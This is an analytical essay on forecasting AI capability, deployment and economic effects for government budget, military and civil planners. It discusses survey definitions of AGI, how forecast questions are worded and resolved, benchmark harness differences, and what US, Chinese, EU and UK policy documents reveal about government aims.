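# Forecasting where government, military and civilian use of AI will lead, and why it is hard

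## What has to be forecast, and where the uncertainty lies

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, who will use them and for what, and how that use will change economies and security. Governments want these forecasts for budgets and defence planning, and companies need them before they build data centres. Most current forecasts concern large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code. These models answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out long jobs with little supervision. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among recent feats the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

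Economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects the United States government's finances ten years ahead for Congress, have to estimate how AI will affect output and public spending. The CBO's February 2026 outlook used economic news up to 3 December 2025. If the office keeps to that calendar, its economists will have to decide in December 2026 what effects to expect by 2035.

In its February outlook, CBO (2026) named the wider adoption of generative AI as one source of faster productivity growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, put CBO's allowance for this at 0.1 percentage point a year over the coming decade, added to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in the non-farm business sector. They estimate that an extra 0.5 point a year would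 raise GDP by about 5 per cent after ten years, which implies that CBO's allowance would raise it by about 1 per cent. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO estimates a roughly two-in-three chance that nominal GDP growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. After those twelve years, growth at the top of that range would leave the economy about 32 per cent larger in money terms than growth at the bottom. AI's effect in the forecast is currently small compared with this uncertainty, and the official has to judge whether to keep it that small.

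That judgement involves four unknowns. The most obvious is what the systems will be able to do. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model within 25 days. The agency's cut-off date last year fell within that period, so any assumptions its economists made about capability were becoming outdated before they published them.

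Public spending depends at least as much on what legislators will want as on the technology. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, federal debt after thirty years would be 39 points of GDP below CBO's baseline, in which it rises from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than national income. Pensions already in payment, for instance, rise with prices rather than wages. For decades, Congress has kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP. If it continues to do so, much of the saving disappears, even with the same productivity gain.

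How fast AI use will spread is a separate question. A tool that exists in 2028 will add little to output in 2035 if hospitals, banks and ministries have not reorganised their work around it.

The last thing to forecast is what effect the use of AI will have. Dynan and colleagues model four scenarios, each adding to the effect of AI that CBO already allows for. In the mildest, productivity growth rises by half a percentage point and all incomes rise in proportion. In the severest, it rises by a full point, but the unemployment rate ends up 2 points higher, labour force participation ends up 4 points lower, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution. Scaling up their output estimate implies that AI would add about 11 per cent to GDP after a decade in the severest scenario, compared with 1 per cent in the official projection. The scenarios don't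 cover the full range of outcomes, because they leave out a future in which AI changes little. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, published in December 2024, CBO would not predict even whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending.

### Capability, deployment, effect

Forecasters often misunderstand one another because they have different stages of AI development and use in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is capability, when a system that can do a given thing first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people have built that ability into widely used products or routines. The third is effect, which they call the onset of societal transformation, when that use measurably changes productivity, jobs or security on a large scale.

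For example, a researcher might predict "AGI by 2030" while an economist predicts no large labour effect until 2045. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or above, though definitions differ and the forecast date depends on the definition. Suppose a company's internal tests show such a system in 2030, but security limits and high running costs keep it in-house until 2032. Firms then buy it, but they redesign jobs slowly, regulators ask for evidence, and wage and employment statistics show no change beyond ordinary noise until the mid-2040s. Both forecasters would be right, because the researcher predicted when the capability would arrive and the economist when it would affect the labour market. The fifteen-year lag would be shorter than the two to four decades American manufacturing took to show the gains from electricity.

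However, the two forecasts are compatible only if the lag is that long. Some people who expect AGI by 2030 also expect it to speed up its own adoption, by adapting to each workplace and solving the problems that hold up ordinary software. They have to reject the economist's date, and defining terms more clearly will not resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues concede that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

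The budget official's horizon of 2035 falls between the two dates, so she may have to describe an economy in which AGI has existed for five years but the labour statistics have hardly moved. Her colleagues in national security could not wait for those statistics to change, because a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely.

The RAND report discloses that large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting between October and December 2025, so it should be read with some care. The human researchers supplied outlines and direction, checked facts and revised the drafts. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers, and each co-author then checked every reference independently. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but they allow that the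 models may share blind spots.

That candour is useful, and checking can catch a fabricated reference. A slant in what the models included would be much harder to spot. The paper recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet three of those organisations built the tools used to draft it. It describes itself as a synthesis of published literature, not a systematic review or original research, and it leaves the case of a long stagnation in AI largely undeveloped. It is more useful as a guide to who disagrees with whom, and why, than as evidence for any particular date.

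### Stated and revealed aims

An actor's stated aim is what it says it wants from AI in a strategy, speech, charter or mission statement, while its revealed aim is what its rules, spending, contracts and actual use of AI show it wants. The two can differ greatly. Evidence of an actor's aims is stronger the more the actor gives up in providing it, and the closer it is to what the actor does.

Speeches and strategies are the weakest evidence because they take little effort to produce, are written for an audience, and have few consequences for anyone when they lapse. For example, OpenAI's declared mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", but a forecaster can infer almost nothing from this about what the company will sell in 2030.

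Binding rules are stronger evidence of what an actor will do, because someone had to win support for them and breaking them carries a penalty. Still, a rule mostly shows what an actor will tolerate. A law that allows AI in welfare offices does not mean that any office will use it. Written law can also mislead about where policy is heading. Read literally, US budget statutes and the Congressional Budget Office's conventions imply that much of federal spending will shrink relative to a fast-growing economy, but decades of votes suggest that legislators will not let that happen.

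Budgets and contracts are stronger evidence still, because the money could have gone elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues treat the capital spending of the large technology firms as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. But the firms that spend most also make the boldest claims, so their spending is poor independent confirmation of those claims. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will succeed first, whatever it privately believes about how soon that will happen. Very rich companies may also have few better uses for the money.

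An inventory of use, which is a ministry's or company's list of the AI systems it runs, comes closer to showing what the organization does because it records deployment. But the organization compiles the list itself and may leave out secret systems. A pilot that six clerks have tried can also take up one line, just like a system that handles every claim.

The strongest evidence comes from logs, audits and field studies that show who uses a system, for which tasks and how often. Asking users is not a substitute, because they can misjudge a tool's effect. In a randomised trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 coding tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

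This order ranks evidence about what actors want now, so it is less reliable for forecasting 2035. Actors cannot show through their conduct that they want a tool that does not yet exist, and their use of current systems reflects the limits of those systems as well as their own wishes. A strategy paper may be the only early sign of an aim that no available product can serve. Where words and conduct conflict, forecasters should rely on conduct for the next year or two, but give speeches some weight, though not much, when forecasting further ahead.

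### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The four unknowns also differ in how far anyone can put odds on them. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the odds, either from how something is made, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. For example, a tax office might use a language model to read a million forms. If it has tested the model on a large random sample of them and found an error rate of 2 per cent, it can expect about 20,000 misread forms. If that rate is exact and the errors are independent, the total will very probably be within 300 of that figure.

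Knight's uncertainty applies where there is no such record of past cases, even if the question is precise. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent and another quarter only 30. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which are the subject of one of the prize problems. The proof arrived long before 2040, whether or not it meets the terms of the prize, and nobody in 2025 could have used past cases to decide which experts to believe.

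Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The effect of AI on jobs and incomes by 2035 is uncertain in this way. Some economists start from the slow spread of earlier technologies, while others model a loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Dynan and colleagues, who include Douglas Elmendorf, director of CBO from 2009 to 2015 (The Center Square), decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, calling the task "exceedingly difficult". Even if people agreed on the probabilities, they would still disagree over whether faster growth whose proceeds all go to owners of capital is better than slower growth that everyone shares.

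Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction altogether. On the view Leonard Savage developed in the 1950s, anyone who makes consistent choices acts as if she held odds, so she may as well write them down. This argument has force, since CBO would still have been using a number, zero, if it had left AI out of its projection. But the odds are one person's, and someone else with the same evidence can hold quite different ones without any error of logic. A forecaster in this position should still give figures, but say that they rest on judgement so that readers don't assume they were calculated from past cases.

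### Popper's argument against prediction

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that long-range forecasts of history are impossible in principle. His reasons were that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Anyone who could state today what science will discover only tomorrow, he reasoned, would already have made the discovery. He held that, for the same reason, no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, using an AI system to make the forecast would not avoid the problem.

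Few people who forecast AI would dispute the first premise, since AI is a product of research. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, and on what it means to predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's logic shows that nobody can state the content of a discovery in advance. It leaves open whether someone can estimate how fast discoveries will arrive, or how much they will improve a measured quantity. An insurer can forecast the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. Popper said his argument still allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

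AI research illustrates this reply well. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year over the past decade, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Nobody in 2016 could have listed those changes, but on these figures, someone who spotted the rate early and extended it would have come close to predicting the overall fall.

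Even if computing power grows at a steady rate, uncertainty about that rate leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient methods, and round the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. If the true growth is fivefold, their forecast will be too high by a factor of 2^9, or 512, after the nine years to the end of 2035. They also consider capability harder to predict from computing power than computing power itself. The budget official can defend a range for computing power and a wider, more doubtful range for capability. Popper's argument still applies to more specific forecasts, such as which occupation a discovery in 2031 will let a machine take over.

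## Fixing the question: which AI, which outcome, by what date

A forecast that gives "AGI by 2035" a 40 per cent chance may be impossible to check in 2035, because two people could watch the same system and disagree over whether it is AGI. To prevent this, the forecaster has to write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the forecast came true. These specify the stage (capability, deployment or effect), the definition of the system or outcome, the threshold it has to reach, who judges whether it has, and the date.

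Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews took in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 per cent said that AGI exists, another 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 4 per cent thought nobody could build it. A sample of 103 can't represent the field, but a larger sample would probably disagree too, because "a wide range" sets no threshold and nobody has the job of deciding when a system qualifies.

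*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes closer to a forecast that someone could check. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 per cent chance of it by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. It forecasts deployment separately, with even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. But no statistical office counts the jobs that AI could do, so in 2034 the author and a critic could each claim to have been right.

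The choice of judge also affects what a percentage means. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The institute's report first described this as the experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The experts could all have predicted a 23 per cent share while being certain that most of the panel would not choose the rapid scenario.

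### What each definition leaves out

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A forecaster who counts tasks may get a different date from one who counts hours or wages. Wages also change as machines take over. If software does bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping is no longer worth much money, and the work that people still do makes up most of the value again. A threshold measured at current wages could therefore keep moving further away. The forecaster can prevent this by fixing the list of tasks and their wages as of one year, say 2025, and should also state whether the list includes physical work.

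An automated coder is a much narrower target. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term for a system that could take over all the programming at an AI company. Such a system could exist while people still chose which experiments to run and little had changed outside the company.

Automated AI research also includes choosing which experiments to run. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly expected systems to change gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, so a forecaster has to pick a point along the way. They disagreed about what would follow, and those in universities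 were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories.

The definition also leaves out how much faster research would become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a verified record on short-term questions. Someone could expect machines to do most AI research and still doubt that progress would triple in speed, for instance because experiments have to wait for computing power.

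Some forecasters define "transformative AI" by a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, which avoids having to judge the machines themselves. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year would have to grow by 20 per cent, doubling its output in under four years instead of 35. Statistical offices already measure growth, so forecasters can check the outcome against official figures. But the definition leaves out military and political effects, and it may give no warning, since the figures appear after the change has begun. A shortage of energy, land or factories could also hold growth far below 20 per cent even if machines did nearly all mental work.

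### What the researchers' survey asked

The most quoted dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defined full automation of labour as achieved when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than a human. Both definitions excluded advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

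Accounts of the survey often change these terms. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, defines HLMI as doing every task "better or more cheaply". Under this wording, a machine that did poor work at a low price would qualify. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI correctly in their summary, but when they compare its date with that for full automation, they use the wording of an older survey by Müller and Bostrom. That wording requires only carrying out most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than doing every task. They also write that full automation requires economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to ignore. Language models drafted their report, which may explain these errors.

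The word "median" is also used loosely here. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 per cent. For full automation, this average matches few respondents' views, because Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the estimates for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100 per cent. When he pooled the task and occupation questions and took the median instead of the mean, he got 2073, although he had very little confidence that the median was the better choice.

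### The dates, by target

The table gives the year by which each group's combined forecast reaches 50 per cent, except where it states another probability.

| Target | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 2042 |
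| Full automation of labour | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 2098 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users | July 2026 | 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users | July 2026 | 2032 |
| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2027 (about 25 per cent) |

The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest survey in the series. AI Impacts, which runs the series, published the survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about a tenth of the recipients, and analysed 1,580 responses. They suspect that the sample includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in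 the journals and conferences that supplied the addresses.

In the AI Impacts series, the HLMI date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the next survey. Over the same surveys, the date for full automation went from 2136 to 2164, then fell to 2116 and 2098. Grace and colleagues checked whether the large shift between 2022 and 2023 came from a change in respondents, since the 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two. They found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

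In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) counted AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and most panelists agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80), so quoting "2050" without the condition overstates the experts' confidence.

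On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, listed even odds of a "weakly general" system by August 2028 and of the "first general AI system" by October 2032. The second definition includes general robotic skills. 80,000 Hours considers it too strict, because robots lag behind, but also too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to finish a long job or produce a new scientific idea. In 2020 the forecast for this second question was 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, although it had moved two years later in the last year of that period.

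*AI 2027* gives the superhuman coder roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025, so the record so far does not favour either early or late dates.

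### A 69-year gap within one survey

Most differences between rows in the table have several causes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Metaculus's users give dates for AGI that are 18 years apart. The two groups are different people using different definitions, and the experts' date assumes that AGI comes before 2100. Nobody can tell from the two dates alone how much each of these contributes to the gap.

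The gap between 2047 and 2116 has fewer possible causes, because Grace and colleagues asked both questions in the same survey and the same month. They put the HLMI question to 1,714 respondents and the full-automation question to 774 others, assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI. The order of the dates is also odd. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation, which is a bundle of tasks. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pair of dates makes no sense and that researchers were probably thinking more clearly about 2047.

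Even so, the two blocks of questions that produced the gap differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. The occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that some people might have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or might have considered adoption despite the instruction not to, but they did not know which explanation was right. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in December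 2024, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. The first group's forecast reached 50 per cent after 17 years and the second's after 34. Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by giving both equal weight.

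The budget official's horizon is 2035, so the early part of each forecast matters more to her than the midpoint. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the chance of HLMI reaches 20 per cent by 2031, but the chance of full automation does not reach 10 per cent until 2037. She could therefore quote the same survey as giving odds above 20 per cent or below 10 per cent for 2035, depending only on how the question was worded. Adamczewski found that the press and other writers had reported the HLMI figures far more often, so the official has probably seen only the higher odds.

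### One model, two scores on one day

A threshold can be ambiguous even when it is stated as a precise number. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might open the era of AGI, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article in Insider.gr (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

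The scores differ because the foundation used two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model information from the test and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing which information stays available to the model over a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation uses the score of 62.7 to compare models and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

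Suppose a forecaster had asked in March whether any AI would score at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. On that September day the answer was yes with one harness and no with the other. A threshold of 60 per cent would have caused no dispute, because both scores were above it, but nobody could have known in March where the scores would fall. The forecaster needed to name the harness in advance, and the right one depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is better for comparing progress across companies, because it holds everything but the model constant. A ministry that plans to buy OpenAI's product, including the software around the model, would learn more from the higher score, though neither score measures how well the model would do the ministry's work.

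### Questions for a ministry, an army and a firm

The head of a ministry that pays housing benefit might ask when AI will "take over casework", because she has to plan staffing for 2030. She needs a forecast of deployment, since a system that works only in a laboratory will not change how many officials she employs.

"Take over" needs a definition. Imagine a year with a million new claims. The system drafts decisions on 700,000 of them, officials sign 450,000 of those drafts unchanged, and the system issues another 80,000 decisions that no official has looked at. Depending on the definition, AI has taken over 70, 53 or 8 per cent of the casework. An official who has to read the file before signing may save little time, so for staffing the strictest count is the most useful. The ministry should not be its own judge, because it may have promised savings to the treasury. The question also has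 to exclude old software that applies fixed rules, and to provide for a change in the law. The result might read:

> In 2030, will a machine-learning system decide at least half of new housing-benefit claims without any official opening the file before the decision goes out? The national audit office will settle this by 30 June 2031, using the share in a random sample of 2,000 claims. If parliament abolishes the benefit before 2031, the question is void.

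With 2,000 claims, the share found in the sample will usually be within about two percentage points of the true share. That is accurate enough for a staffing plan, and the rule that the sample settles the question prevents an argument if the result is 51 per cent.

An army choosing between crewed and uncrewed supply lorries for the 2030s needs a forecast of capability, and it can act as soon as a reliable vehicle exists:

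> By 31 December 2029, will an uncrewed lorry deliver its load in at least 18 of 20 runs, each on an unfamiliar 60-kilometre route, with radio and satellite navigation jammed and no remote driver? The army's test establishment will run the trial, and any run it stops for safety counts as a failure. If it holds no trial, the question is void.

Luck plays a larger part in this one. If runs are independent, a lorry that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has about a 21 per cent chance of passing, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of failing. More runs would reduce both errors but cost more. The last sentence also matters, because if the absence of a trial counted as "no", the forecast would partly be about the army's budget.

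An insurance firm may already have the technology and want to know whether it will pay. Its question concerns effect, which requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in January 2027 the firm draws lots to decide which 20 of its 40 claims offices receive an AI system:

> Will the 20 offices with the system settle motor claims in 2028 at an average cost at least 15 per cent lower than the other 20 offices? The cost includes staff, licences and correcting mistakes, but not payments to customers. The firm's external auditor will decide the answer by 31 March 2029.

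Without the second group of offices, the firm might credit AI with savings that came from a mild winter or a simpler claims form.

### If abilities stay uneven

Some researchers doubt that AGI is a threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that systems may remain exceptional at some tasks and poor at others, so there may never be a day when they become generally intelligent. They cite Hendrycks and others, who scored models against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57, but the scores average very different abilities, and long-term memory was a critical weakness. If the weakest ability catches up last, systems will by then have far surpassed people in other respects, and may have become dangerous in some of them. A forecast of when the weakest ability reaches human level would then miss most of what matters.

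*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that AI abilities arrive in isolated jumps, with performance leaping on a few tasks and staying flat on others. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance across over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect models to do most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, with success rates between 88 and 97 per cent.

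This supports thresholds that count a share of tasks, because such a share is meaningful when progress is broad enough to raise success rates on most tasks together. It offers much less support for a threshold of "every task". Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes physical work, and they counted work as a success if it was only just good enough. Even the success rates they forecast for 2030 fall short of what replacing a worker would require. At those rates, a week of ten such tasks would pass without a failure between 28 and 74 per cent of the time, if failures were independent. The budget official would do better to ask separately about text-based and physical work, with a required success rate for each, than to wait for a single date on which AI becomes general.

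## Finding out what civil governments want from AI

A tax office or welfare ministry's decision to buy or refuse an AI system can affect millions of people, so anyone forecasting deployment needs some idea of what governments want AI for. The United States is the best place to try the method because it has left evidence at most levels of the ranking set out earlier, from speeches, which count for least, through rules and budgets to inventories of AI use.

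### Washington, from speeches to inventories

"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," President Trump said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the same aim. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and Trump treats "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance as a matter of national security in a passage that Ernest Chiang quotes on his website. A forecaster could infer that the administration would rather build AI than restrain it, but not which offices would use it or for what.

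The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more specific. According to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for AI-run experiments. The order gave the department 270 days to show a first version working on at least one scientific problem. A forecaster can check whether the department met that deadline, but can't check the broader aim to "transform" how scientists do research.

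Purchasing rules come closer to what agencies do. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). An agency that buys a large language model must now require in the contract that the model be truthful when users ask for facts and not favour an ideology. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. But vendors can meet the minimum disclosure rules with a usage policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides and an inbox for complaints. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. It is good evidence of what the administration objects to in a model,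 but not of what agencies will do with the models they buy.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no compulsory licence. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, still call it a notable shift for an administration that had been nearly hands-off. The funding suggests a smaller shift, because the order provides no new money and directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to find out whether any existing grant programme has some to spare for AI that detects software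 flaws.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary, so it is closer to a speech than to a rule. It has since become easier to check because the companies set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed in December to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

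On the day the accord was signed, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute. The accord's name is therefore not evidence that the technology has reached a new level of capability.

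Inventories are stronger evidence than any of these documents. The 2025 inventory, which OMB released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase as 105 per cent, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives it as 69 per cent, and makes the total five times that of 2023. The growth rates differ because they start from different counts for 2024. The higher count, 2,133, appears in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, and probably includes agencies that reported late. Extending each rate for three more years gives about 31,000 uses in 2028 from the first and 17,500 from the second.

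Neither growth rate measures how much more work AI does. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the increase comes from new reporting rules, since FedScoop found an agency that had begun to list research projects it used to leave out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reduced one source of error by following the same 11 agencies. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO, 2025), it counted 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, with uses of generative AI up about ninefold. That is better evidence of real growth, although each agency still decides what counts as one use.

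### China, the European Union and Britain

China's government sets numerical targets. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It also calls for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues AI Plus.

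The plan doesn't make clear what its percentages are percentages of, so they aren't yet a finished forecast question. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a smart device, China could pass 70 per cent with little change in its factories or offices. Local officials who are accountable for the target also have a reason to count generously. A forecaster could reasonably think it very likely that Beijing will announce success in 2027, and much less likely that an independent survey would find most firms using AI agents in their daily work, so she should write these as two questions.

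The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law with heavy fines, so it is stronger evidence of what governments want than any strategy. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but before then the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Statutes are therefore better evidence of the direction of policy than of its timing. Someone who read the Act in 2024 and forecast that employers would be under these duties by the end of 2026 would have been wrong, even though the law was not repealed.

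In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the new Labour government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. Over the same period, ministers adopted an action plan to expand public computing power for AI research twentyfold by 2030. The two years without a bill show that the government put other things first, though it may not have dropped the idea. A forecaster who gave more weight to the government's actions than to the manifesto would have lowered her odds of a bill well before September 2026.

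### Why an aim to lead has no destination

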